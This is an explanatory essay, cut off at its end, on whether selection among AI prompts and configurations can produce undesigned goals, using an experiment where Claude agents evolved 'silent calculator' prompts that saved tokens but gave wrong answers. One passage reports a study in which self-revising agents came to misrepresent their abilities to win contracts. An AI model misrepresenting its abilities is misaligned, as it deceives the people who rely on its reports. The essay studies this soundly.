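# Can selection among AI configurations produce goals that nobody designed?

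## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Selection among AI configurations happens when people, markets or programs keep and copy some versions of an AI system and drop others. A configuration is anything that varies between AI systems and can be copied, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message), the code around the model, its stored memory, a persona, or a set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The selection regime is the set of rules or circumstances that determine which configurations stay, spread or vanish. In living things, selection has produced eyes, wings and migrations that look purposeful although nobody planned them. Biologists call this apparent purposefulness teleonomy. The question is whether selection among AI configurations can have a similar result, and whether that result can amount to a goal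 that no person gave the system.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in selection among AI configurations. Twenty AI agents worked on arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Every answer, right or wrong, earned 100 units of currency. In one version of the market, each output token (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. Each agent started with 1,000 units, and when its balance fell below zero, the program replaced it with a new agent. The new agent's prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

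In the first round, the agents used 309 tokens on average. An agent that continued to use that many would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. By round 25, the average had fallen to 160 tokens, which still led to losses, but smaller ones, and the share of correct answers had dropped from 37% to 10%. The prompts in the last rounds contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

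No person wrote those lines. In their starting prompt, the researchers said only that the agent worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number with a tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the prompt under an instruction to vary the text, and that instruction did not refer to money or tokens. The natural reading is that the line about silence is there at the end because agents that carried it spent less and left more copies. Is the line *for* saving tokens, as a heart is for pumping blood, or does it merely have that effect? If it is for saving tokens, does an agent using it have saving as a goal? The wording of the prompt cannot settle either question, even though it sounds like someone's policy.

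### Selection when the copied thing is a prompt

The usual test for selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals in a population differ (variation); the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation); and fitness is heritable, so that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he offers two formulations of his own.

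The token market meets each condition. The rewriting step supplies variation, since it may add, drop or rephrase any sentence. Heredity is present because each new prompt starts from an old one and keeps much of its character. Bankruptcy and copying from the five most profitable agents make some prompts spread faster than others. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without payments or bankruptcies, in which the program removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen prompts. This version still had variation and heredity, but no differential propagation.

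As Lewontin words it, the heredity condition requires a copy to inherit its parent's success, which a resemblance in wording does not guarantee. Suppose a rewriting program always preserved a prompt's friendly greeting but scrambled its instructions about length. The copies would resemble their parent, but copies of a prompt that used few tokens would use no fewer than copies of any other prompt, so selection for low token use would not reduce it from one generation to the next.

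The principles otherwise require little. Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allows cultural inheritance, the closest biological parallel to copying a text. Competitors don't need to fight over a scarce resource. Two bacterial strains with more food than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. The thing being copied doesn't need to be alive, either. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman's group in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules in a test tube, and variants that replicated faster took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

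How well a prompt does depends on its surroundings in the same way. In the other market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent with the 10% accuracy seen late in the token market would lose an average of 350 units a round there and be gone in about three rounds. Agents in that market ended at 94% accuracy, with prompts telling them to double-check their calculations. So anyone who claims that selection favoured some configuration also needs to say under which regime.

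Markets are one of three kinds of process that now select among configurations outside such experiments. Businesses try out agents with different prompts or surrounding software, drop those that do badly and copy those that make money, and nobody has to write down what counts as good. Pilgrim and colleagues intended their bankruptcy rule as a rough model of this, although their agents never traded or communicated with one another.

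In automated search, an engineer chooses a task and a way to score it, so a person has at least decided what the score should measure. A program then generates many prompts, tests them, keeps the high scorers and produces variants of those. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two tools that Pilgrim and colleagues discuss, use evolutionary algorithms to search for prompts in this way.

In self-revision, an agent reviews its results and rewrites its own instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zonghao Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and revised themselves between bids. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. This fits Lewontin's scheme awkwardly, because each agent changes by reflection rather than being replaced by rivals. An agent that can see which bids won may also be aiming at the result. The agents in the token market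 could not do that because nobody told them the payment rule and they had no feedback or memory.

### Where the word "teleonomy" comes from

Biologists needed a way to talk about undesigned purposes long before anyone selected among AI configurations. The older word was teleology, explanation by goals or purposes. By the middle of the twentieth century it had a bad name among biologists because it seemed to imply that a future state causes a present one, or that a mind had planned the organism. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead. He argued, in a passage quoted in *Teleonomy* (Hennig, 2011), that recognising and describing such a system does not commit anyone to the idea that its end causes it.

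Hennig points out that Aristotle, whom Pittendrigh blamed for the confusion, had kept the end of a process apart from the cause that starts it. Pittendrigh's word was also not new. The psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 for describing people by what they seem to be trying to do, without supposing an inner trait that makes them do it. But Hennig defends the separation of description from explanation, which is useful with AI systems too. An observer can record that a line of prompts tends towards short answers before knowing why, and the record remains valid even if selection turns out not to explain the tendency.

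Mayr (1961) adopted the new word but limited it to systems that operate on a program, by which he meant above all the code in an organism's DNA. He argued that a bird setting out on migration acts purposefully, while natural selection does not, because a historical process has no program to run. Similarly, if the agents that survive in a market tend to be brief, that is no evidence that the market has brevity as a goal.

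Mayr's definition fits AI badly in another way. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993) transcribes parts of a 1988 book in which Mayr says it doesn't matter whether the program came from slow selection, a single lucky mutation or individual learning. Mayr had already counted a programmed computer among the things that can act purposefully. His definition therefore makes nearly all software teleonomic, including software that does exactly what its programmer wanted, so it doesn't distinguish designed purposes from undesigned ones. Other biologists used the word differently. George Williams, for instance, used it as the name for the study of adaptation. The sense that suits this question is closest to Julian Huxley's phrase, quoted by Mayr, about the "apparent purposefulness" of organisms. In this sense, teleonomy is apparent purposefulness that comes from a natural process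 such as selection and not from anyone's intention. The word "apparent" leaves open whether there is actually a goal.

### Function, goal-directed behaviour and represented goals

People who say that selection has given a system a purpose may mean that one of its traits has a function, that the system behaves in a goal-directed way, or that it represents a goal. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

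Function is the weakest of these terms. On the selected-effect theory, one of several, a trait's function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there now. The heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only pumping is its function. *Functional explanation* points out that a heart in fibrillation still has that function, although it is failing to perform it. Its behaviour does not tend towards any outcome, and no part of it represents circulation as something to achieve. Okasha (2022) makes the same point in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, noting that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

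Behaviour is goal-directed when it keeps tending to one outcome although the starting point or the obstacles change. There is a long dispute over whether that is enough, but a thermostat at least looks like a case, and Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts it as arguably one. Open a window in winter and the heating runs for longer; light a fire and it shuts off. Take the simplest kind, in which a strip made of two metals bends as it warms and breaks a circuit at a point the manufacturer has fixed. It holds the room near 20 degrees without containing anything that stands for 20 degrees and that the device consults. It has no selected-effect function either, if an engineer drew it up from scratch last week. It has a function in the sense that the engineer meant it to do something, and the purpose is the engineer's. (A digital thermostat, which compares its reading with a stored number, is already a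 harder case.)

Observers can easily mistake flexible behaviour in animals for planning. *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders, seem to study the ground before they set off, then make long detours around obstacles and lose sight of their prey on the way. According to experiments that Okasha reports, the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, and the rule happens to lead it along the most direct route. The spider can reach its prey from many starting points this way without an inner plan of the route.

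A represented goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides the choice of action towards it. An ordinary chess program has one, because it tests for checkmate and favours moves that lead to checkmate or to positions it scores as promising. Its play is also goal-directed, since it adapts to whatever the opponent does. Suppose the program is changed so that it looks only one move ahead, plays checkmate if that is available, and otherwise makes the first legal move on its list. The test for checkmate still guides its choice, but its games no longer tend towards checkmate, and any competent opponent will beat it. So a system can represent a goal without behaving in a way that reliably leads to it. If a programmer wrote the checkmate test directly, the goal did not come from selection in either version.

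When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright used the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them constant. Wright took its function to be maintaining a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks this is slightly wrong about the biology and that the movement more likely helps the plankton avoid predators, but he accepts the principle that selection may favour one thing while the organism pursues another that usually accompanies it.

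Something similar could be true of the silent calculators. Saving tokens is a good candidate for the function of "Silence is mandatory", if selection explains why such lines spread. But the line does not behave, so any goal-directed behaviour needs a different bearer (the thing to which we ascribe a function or goal), and the obvious choice is the running agent. Pilgrim and colleagues gave their agents the same kind of sum in every round, so their results do not show whether a silent agent would find new ways of staying brief if the task got in its way. The agents also had no information about their balances from which to form a represented goal. But the model reads the prompt, which is in English, so an agent might represent silence as something to achieve while representing nothing about money. The comparison with biology is little help here, because genes do not contain sentences that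 the organism can read.

### The five judgements

Deciding whether selection gave a particular AI system a goal that nobody designed requires five judgements, roughly in this order.

1. Was there selection, so that differences in success explain why the trait is common, and not chance or a bias in the way the copying or rewriting step changes things?
2. Which effect of the trait caused the success, and which effects merely came along with it?
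3. Did any person, organisation or AI system have the resulting purpose in mind when setting up or steering the selection?
4. Would this selection regime favour a system that pursues a goal over one with fixed habits that happen to pay?
5. Does the system's behaviour keep tending to one outcome when someone changes its starting point or puts obstacles in its way?

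## Showing that selection, and not the rewriting step or chance, shaped the trait

A trait can become common among AI configurations because those that have it are copied more, because the model that rewrites them tends to add it, or because a small population drifted that way by chance. The result may look the same in each case. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated three populations of 1,000 singers who learn songs from one another. In all three, songs became simpler and more repetitive over 20 generations, and the three curves look almost identical. In the first population, simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, learners preferred teachers with complex songs, but forgetting simplified the songs more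 than selection made them complex.

Someone who heard only the songs could not tell which population they came from. An observer of AI configurations has a better chance, because researchers can run the rewriting step without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues did this in the market experiment with the silent calculators.

### What each market paid for

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of their two markets and the neutral version ten times, with 25 rounds per run. In every round, all 20 agents got the same problem, of the form (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The three conditions used the same ten sets of problems, so differences in difficulty cannot explain their different outcomes. The researchers also switched off extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. Any working an agent wrote out was therefore part of its ordinary output, which the token market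 charged for.

In the market that fined errors, an agent that gets a share *a* of its answers right earns an average of 100 − 500(1 − *a*) units a round, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. In the token market, an agent that uses *t* tokens earns 100 − *t* units, so it breaks even at 100 tokens. The starting agents were far from breaking even in either market. They lost an average of 215 units a round where errors were fined and about as much in the token market, so they were likely to go bankrupt equally soon in both.

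Bankruptcy was a noisier guide to prompt quality in the other market than in the token market, though the averages don't show this. Losses in the token market were steady. In the other market, a correct answer added 100 units and a wrong one took away a net 400, so three errors in a row bankrupted a new agent. If errors were independent, about a quarter of the starting agents (0.63³) would be gone after three rounds, while others with prompts no better than theirs would survive on lucky answers.

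| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Output tokens, first to last round | Agents replaced per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 |

By the end, the average agent in the market that fined errors was earning about 70 units a round, while the average agent in the token market was still losing 60. A new agent that behaved like the average one in the token market would have gone bankrupt in its seventeenth round, so selection could still act there. The prompts had also diverged. Late prompts in the market that fined errors included "Work through each problem step by step" and "you think out loud", while those in the token market included "Do not write a single word".

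### The Price equation

Biologists have a standard way to split a change like this into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published it in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here *z* is any measurable property of a configuration, such as the number of tokens an agent uses with a given prompt, and z̄ is its average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. The fitness *w* of a configuration is the number of descendants it has in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness. In a market where agents can survive from round to round, a survivor counts as its own descendant. Δz, without the bar, is the average *z* of a single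 parent's descendants minus the parent's own *z*. E is the average over all parents. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of *wz* minus w̄z̄. It is positive if configurations with high *z* tend to leave more descendants than others and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

If *q* is a parent's share of the old population, then the share of the new population that descends from it is *q′* = *qw*/w̄. The new average is the sum of *q′*(*z* + Δz) over all parents, and the old average is the sum of *qz*. The new average minus the old is therefore the sum of (*q′* − *q*)*z* plus the sum of *q′*Δz. The first sum reflects only changes in how common each kind is and equals Cov(w, z)/w̄. The second reflects only differences between parents and their descendants and equals E(wΔz)/w̄.

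Four invented prompts show how it works:

| Prompt | Tokens used (z) | Copies left (w) | Average tokens used by its copies | Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 140 | +40 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 220 | +20 |
| C | 300 | 1 | 320 | +20 |
| D | 400 | 0 | – | – |

The parents' average token use is 250 and their average fitness is 1. The average of *w* times *z* is (200 + 200 + 300 + 0)/4 = 175, so the covariance is 175 − 250 = −75. The average of *w* times Δz is (80 + 20 + 20 + 0)/4 = 30. Selection therefore lowers average token use by 75 and the rewriting step raises it by 30, for a total change of −45. This matches a direct count, since the four copies use 205 tokens on average, 45 fewer than the parents.

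The second term is the transmission bias, the change that the copying or rewriting step introduces by itself. This label is accurate only if nothing else alters the configurations between generations. Frank stresses that the term includes every influence the selection term leaves out, even a lightning strike. If a provider replaced the underlying model between two rounds, the same prompts might produce longer answers, and the second term would include that change. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem by using one fixed version of Claude throughout.

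In genetics the second term is usually close to zero, because DNA copying is accurate and mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Nettle argues that this is why biologists can usually infer selection from steady change in one direction, while people who study songs or stories cannot. A language model rewriting a prompt is much more like a singer passing on a song than like DNA copying, because its changes depend on what the text means and on the model's own tendencies.

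Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that the equation is an identity that holds for any two generations and makes no prediction, so a non-zero covariance term does not by itself show that anything systematic happened. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, notes that pure chance can inflate the covariance. Even in the neutral runs, the two agents that the program removed at random would seldom have exactly average token use, so the covariance in a given round would seldom be exactly zero. Gardner describes a remedy in which fitness is defined as a configuration's expected number of descendants, not the number it happened to leave. This expected number can't be observed directly, but repeated runs give an estimate of it.

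### What the neutral runs can and cannot settle

The neutral runs were meant to estimate the bias, which looks large. Without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% and token use from 310 to 383. Pilgrim and colleagues report that neither change is statistically significant. For accuracy, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real trend) was 0.039 taken alone and 0.117 after they corrected for having run twelve tests. But ten runs are few enough to miss a real bias, and the researchers say they cannot rule one out. Any bias would also have acted quickly, because the program replaced only two agents in twenty each round, leaving the average prompt in round 25 just two or three rewrites away from the founder of its line. Claude may tend to expand a bare two-sentence prompt when asked for a variation.

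This matters most for the market that fined errors. Accuracy rose by 57 points there, to 94%, but it also rose by 29 points, to 67%, in the neutral runs, which had no selection. The rise to 94% is therefore weak evidence of selection on its own. Comparing it with the neutral result does favour selection, though not overwhelmingly (p = 0.041). Token use also rose, but agents ended at 443 tokens against 383 in the neutral runs, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of their four market changes to selection, but not the rise in token use.

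The fall in answer length and accuracy in the token market is much better evidence of selection, because it went against the bias of the rewriting step. Rewriting alone tended to make answers longer and more accurate, but the agents that paid for tokens ended with answers 223 tokens shorter and 57 points less accurate than those in the neutral runs. Selection and bias also opposed each other in Nettle's third population, but there the bias won. The measurements cover token use and accuracy, however, and the lines about silence are selected examples. Showing that selection spread those lines would require counting them in both the market runs and the neutral ones.

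We can't conclude that bias accounts for 29/57 of the rise in accuracy and selection for the rest, because the two contributions need not add up. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, by Okasha and Otsuka, explains why. In the example above, suppose that every prompt had left exactly one copy and that D's copy had used 400 tokens like its parent, because D was already wordy enough. The average change would then have been (40 + 20 + 20 + 0)/4 = 20. A neutral run measures this unweighted average, but the second term of the Price equation came to 30 because prompt A grew most when rewritten and also left the most copies.

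Without selection, token use would have risen by 20. It actually fell by 45, so selection made a difference of −65. Without bias, it would have fallen by 75, so bias made a difference of +30. These differences add up to −35, but the actual change was −45. Okasha and Otsuka trace such gaps to the covariance between relative fitness and bias (10 in this example), which both differences include. The differences add up to the actual change only when this covariance is zero.

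The bias may also depend on what the model is given to rewrite. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of language models for 50 steps with no selection, and found that properties such as length tended towards an equilibrium from above or below. They measured the texts themselves, not how an agent behaves when prompted with them. If prompts work similarly, rewriting would shift a silent calculator more than any agent in the neutral runs, because it starts further from Claude's usual style. Selection in the token market would then have had to overcome an even stronger bias. The experiment recorded each agent's parent and token use, so anyone with the data can check this by comparing parents with their copies inside the market and calculating both terms of the equation there.

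Turnover is another weakness of the control. The program replaced two agents a round in the neutral runs but only 0.74 in the market that fined errors, so the neutral prompts went through nearly three times as much rewriting. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two to match or exceed turnover in both markets. This is cautious because it probably exaggerates the bias from rewriting in the market that fined errors, but it makes the size of that bias hard to estimate.

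Researchers in artificial life, who study evolving populations inside computers, have a more closely matched control. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a "neutral shadow model" for Ecolab, a simulation of competing species. Each time the species' numbers change in the main simulation, the program applies the same set of changes to a second population, the shadow, but assigns them to species at random. The shadow has exactly as much growth and decline as the original, but no species in it has a lasting advantage. A market experiment could do the same by repeating a real run's bankruptcies and replacements on the same schedule and choosing the affected agents at random.

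### Traits that move without a price

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though agents lost nothing by giving wrong answers. Biologists call this a correlated response, in which selection on one trait also changes another that tends to go with it. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral runs (0.78), so the markets did not create it. It arises because Claude does long multiplication by writing out the intermediate steps, and an agent whose prompt forbids this has to guess.

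The Price equation applies to this case unchanged. Suppose the four invented prompts have accuracies of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, in the same order as their token use, and leave the same numbers of copies as before. The parents' average accuracy is 40%. The average of fitness times accuracy is (20 + 30 + 50 + 0)/4 = 25, so the covariance between fitness and accuracy is 25 − 40 = −15. Selection therefore lowers average accuracy by 15 points in one generation, even though the payment rule doesn't depend on accuracy.

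A trait can therefore spread because of selection even if no one rewarded it, so the lack of a reward is not a reason to rule selection out. Nor does a trait's spread under selection prove that the regime rewarded it. Selection for low token use also increased inaccuracy, and the covariance alone does not show which of the two was rewarded.

The collapse was predictable in this experiment because Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic knowing from earlier research that models get more sums right when they write out their working. They expect such links to be harder to foresee elsewhere, and mention that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. A link can also disappear. If a later model could multiply five-digit numbers without writing anything down, the same penalty on tokens might not reduce its accuracy.

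### The records to ask for

Outside the laboratory, the most useful record is a list of which configuration each new one was copied from, because without it we can only guess at fitness. Pilgrim and colleagues traced every agent to one of the 20 founders of its run. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. But the neutral runs also lost founding lines, ending with an average of 6.7 of the 20, so the loss of most early versions of a prompt is not by itself evidence of selection.

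Lineages also show which agents should not be counted as independent evidence. Twenty agents with a common ancestor would resemble one another even without selection, so they are not twenty separate confirmations that selection favors silence. For this reason, Pilgrim and colleagues counted each run as one observation. Some cases will have no usable lineage. Nettle warns that the idea of an ancestor stops being helpful when very many sources each influence a text slightly. If an engineer assembles a prompt from a dozen older ones and some advice found online, the prompt has no clear parent, and it is doubtful whether *w* means anything.

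A neutral control has to be run on the system being studied. Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of sum, with agents that never traded or talked to one another, so their estimate of the bias should not be applied to a different system. Even the direction of the bias may differ. Perez and colleagues found that, with the same instructions, texts became shorter on average when GPT-3.5 or Llama3-8B passed them on and longer when Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4o-mini did. The bias was also stronger when the instruction was open-ended, such as to continue a text, than when it was to rephrase a text without changing its meaning. Pilgrim and colleagues' instruction was fairly open, since it let Claude change even the framing.

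The exact wording of the rewriting instruction can greatly affect how much the results vary. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs for steering an agent around a grid 300 times in succession, and accepted every valid result. They tried 50 phrasings of the request with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When they asked for a program "with a small mutation applied", the model produced an average of 1.7 different program structures over 300 rewrites. When they asked for "exploratory modifications", it produced 140, about as many as a conventional method that replaces parts of the program at random. Most phrasings gave results nearer the low end, and some that seemed to mean the same thing gave very different results. The amount of variation also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 kept a single structure throughout some runs,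 while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225.

A population of near-identical configurations is therefore weak evidence of selection, since rewriting alone can produce one. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that engineers run chains of rewrites without selection before they settle on an instruction, to find one that keeps producing new forms. Such chains can also serve as a control for someone investigating a suspicious trait. The investigator can take an early version of the prompt, have the same model rewrite it under the same instruction as many times as it was originally rewritten, and see whether the trait still appears.

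Repeated runs help rule out chance. In the token market, token use fell in all ten runs. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the probability of all ten going the same way would have been 2 in 1,024. A commercial market happens only once, but several firms that worked under the same payment rule and did not copy each other come close to being separate runs. A firm that has kept its early prompts can also start again from them, several times with selection and several times without.

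## Working out what the trait was selected for

A trait that spreads by selection usually has several effects, some of which don't help it spread. For instance, the demands for silence in the token market both saved tokens and led to wrong answers. Under the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is whichever of its effects explains why the trait is present.

### Function as a matter of history

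The philosopher Larry Wright proposed the basic idea in a 1973 article. Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that the article reoriented the whole debate. According to Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and if Z results from X being there.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that Wright did not use "because" to mean that earlier things like X had done Z. He allowed that X might be there now because it does Z now, and she objects that he never explained how a present fact could have that effect. Her own definition is explicitly historical. An item has a direct function if it is a copy of earlier items, those items did something thanks to properties that the copying preserved, and the item exists partly because they did it. Suppose a line about silence in a parent prompt saved tokens by keeping answers short, and the prompt was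 copied for that reason. Then saving tokens is the function of the same line in the copies.

Millikan accepts the odd consequence that if scattered molecules accidentally formed an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have no history. Likewise, if an engineer who knew nothing of the experiment typed "Silence is mandatory" today, the line would have the engineer's purpose but no selected function. The line also had no selected function when Claude first wrote it in the market, no matter how many tokens it saved that day.

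Karen Neander developed a similar theory in the same years, but she offered it as an analysis of what modern biologists mean by "function". Millikan meant hers to describe what functions are, as chemistry describes what water is. So Millikan can accept that William Harvey worked out the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, just as people recognised water before they knew any chemistry.

Working out what a trait was selected for requires deciding how much of its history counts. The ancestors of ostriches flew, but ostriches use their wings for balance and display. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) reports that Godfrey-Smith answered such cases in 1994 by restricting functions to effects that explain why selection has recently maintained the trait. Paul Griffiths suggested that "recently" should mean a period long enough for the trait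 to have begun to degenerate if it had been useless.

For prompts, that period may be only weeks. If the token market fined errors instead of charging for tokens, lines about silence might survive for a few rounds as leftovers. Rewriting the prompts repeatedly without selection would show how many rewrites a useless line usually survives, which would give a value for Griffiths's measure in that population.

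Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that the theory's main strength is that it accounts for three things. First, it separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and holds up glasses, but only breathing explains why people have noses. Second, it makes statements of function explanatory, so "zebra stripes deter biting flies" can answer the question of why zebras have stripes. Third, it allows for malfunction. A trait's function depends on its history, not on what it can do now, so a broken arm keeps its function even when it can't perform it.

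A prompt can fail in more than one way. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* distinguishes a broken coffee machine from a working one with no coffee in it. If a rewrite turned "Do not write a single word" into "Do not write a single word of German", the new line would be broken. If a provider switched to a model that writes out its steps whatever the prompt says, the original line would be intact but would lack the conditions it needs. The wrong answers in the token market fit neither case. A customer would call them a failure, but a line that produces cheap wrong answers is doing what explains its presence.

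### Selection for brevity, selection of wrong answers

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to draw the distinction needed for this judgement. The toy is a closed container with several levels, and the holes between levels get smaller towards the bottom. It holds balls of different sizes. Balls of the same size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. When the toy is shaken, only the green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* being small, since repainting the balls would not change which ones fall through.

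The same test works on the token market. An agent that guessed right earned as much as one that guessed wrong. An agent that added 200 tokens of chatter to its guess would have been no more accurate and would have ended up with 200 fewer units. So there was selection for low token use and selection of wrong answers. Wrong answers were selected because they correlated with low token use, just as green balls were selected because the small balls were green.

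Pilgrim and colleagues charged only for output tokens, not for the length of the prompt, so selection favored short answers but not short prompts. One late prompt contained the words "respond as quickly as possible", although the market did not measure time. If that line has a function, it is to save tokens. Another read "You exist only to compute and submit". The market did pay for submitting an answer, but every agent submitted one in every round, so there was no variation in submitting for selection to act on. The instruction to submit goes back to the researchers' own starting prompt.

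A harder problem is that a line is passed on with the rest of its prompt. Geneticists use the term "hitchhiking" for the equivalent in DNA, where a change that does nothing can spread because it sits inside a useful gene. "You are a silent calculator" might be common only because it shared a prompt with "Do not write a single word". An investigator can check by removing the line from early prompts that contained it, running both versions on the same sums and comparing token use. If two lines have the same effect, removing either one may change nothing, so the investigator should also try removing both.

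This measures what the line does now, but its function depends on what it did when it was selected. Millikan compares the relation to litmus paper turning red in acid. The colour is excellent evidence of acidity, but it isn't what makes the liquid acidic. In this experiment, inferring the line's past effects from its present ones is unusually safe, because the researchers used one fixed model and have published the evolved prompts. The inference would be much weaker if the underlying model had changed twice since the line first appeared.

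### Traits that last without being copied

Millikan's definition of a direct function requires copying, a restriction that Garson considers arbitrary. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one connection is left, because the connections compete and the losers withdraw. The connections have no offspring, but one outlasts the others because of something it does, so Garson sees no reason to deny it a function. In his generalised theory, a function is an activity that caused a trait to be reproduced *or retained* more than others in a population. This matters for AI because an agent may keep some of its notes, tools or habits and drop others without copying any of them.

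The standard objection concerns rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness has caused some rocks to last longer than others. But nobody thinks that hardness is *for* resisting the waves, or that a rock that wears away has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, since one rock wearing away makes no difference to the rest. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones.

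Garson replied with a measure called linkage, the number of pairs whose members affect each other's chances divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. For nerve connections competing over one muscle fibre, it is close to 1. Critics responded with new examples in which any rock can smash into any other. Brandon Conley described rocks in a rock tumbler, and Peter Schulte described rocks rolling down a mountain.

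In 2024 Garson conceded the point and changed the definition. Members of a population must now affect one another's prospects through their use of shared resources, with one member's use helping or hindering another's. This excludes rocks in a tumbler, which damage each other without using up anything the others need. Schulte had proposed a similar definition but required competition, whereas Garson also allows cooperation, as when animals at a waterhole drive off another species together.

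The token market meets the new condition because there were only five places for parents, and an agent that held one kept another out. Bankruptcy is not the reason, since each agent's balance depended only on its own output. If places of this kind count as resources, the twenty agents were a population.

Lewontin's two well-fed bacterial strains are under selection but fail the condition, because neither affects the other's prospects. Pierrick Bourrat used this example to argue that Garson had arbitrarily picked one notion of a population. Garson defends the choice by arguing that functions should not depend on where an investigator draws a boundary, and that whether individuals share a resource is a fact about the world. So two firms that serve different customers and never see each other's prompts should not be treated as one population merely because one firm's prompts multiply faster.

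The new condition probably doesn't rule out every counterexample. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine in which smooth ball bearings are more likely to fall into gaps, where the machine duplicates them. Garson says that the bearings have no functions because they don't affect each other's chances. But if there are only a few gaps, a bearing in one keeps another out, so the bearings do share a resource. The token market is similar to this machine, so anyone who grants a function to the silent prompts but not to the smooth bearings needs a further reason. Bourrat would grant functions even to the rocks and treat them as an uninteresting case, which causes few problems for someone who only wants to know why a line is in a prompt.

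### A single agent that edits itself

Suppose an agent writes a page of instructions for itself and revises the page after each task. The agent has no competitors and is never copied. Whether its instructions can have selected functions depends on whether there is a population for selection to act on, and on what the members of that population are.

Successive versions of the agent are poor candidates for competing units, because Monday's version is gone when Tuesday's begins and the two never draw on a resource at the same time. If the versions become steadily more cautious, that is a change in one agent, and selection between versions isn't needed to explain it.

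Drafts are a better candidate. If the agent writes three versions of an instruction, tries each and keeps the one that works best, the drafts compete for a single place. Their linkage is 1, as with the connections on a muscle fibre, and the function of the surviving draft is whatever made it win. Notes can form a population too. If the page has room for forty notes and the agent discards the least useful one whenever it adds another, the notes compete for space. They do not compete if the page can grow without limit and the agent discards nothing. Garson makes a similar point about nerve cells whose connection strengthens just because they are often active together: nothing loses its place, so there is no selection and no new function. Likewise, an instruction gains no new function when an agent underlines it each time it works.

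Roloff suspects that the hardest part of finding selection inside one individual is showing that it acts within a clearly bounded population. Garson does not count a whole brain region as such a population. He roughly estimates that a part of the hippocampus with 250,000 nerve cells has a linkage below 0.1, much lower than the pile of rocks' linkage, and he counts only the connections competing for the same target. For a self-editing agent, the relevant evidence is therefore rejected drafts and deleted notes. If there are none, and the agent reasoned its way to a new instruction and wrote it down, the instruction has no selected function of its own, though it may still derive a function from whatever produced it.

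### Functions that come from a maker

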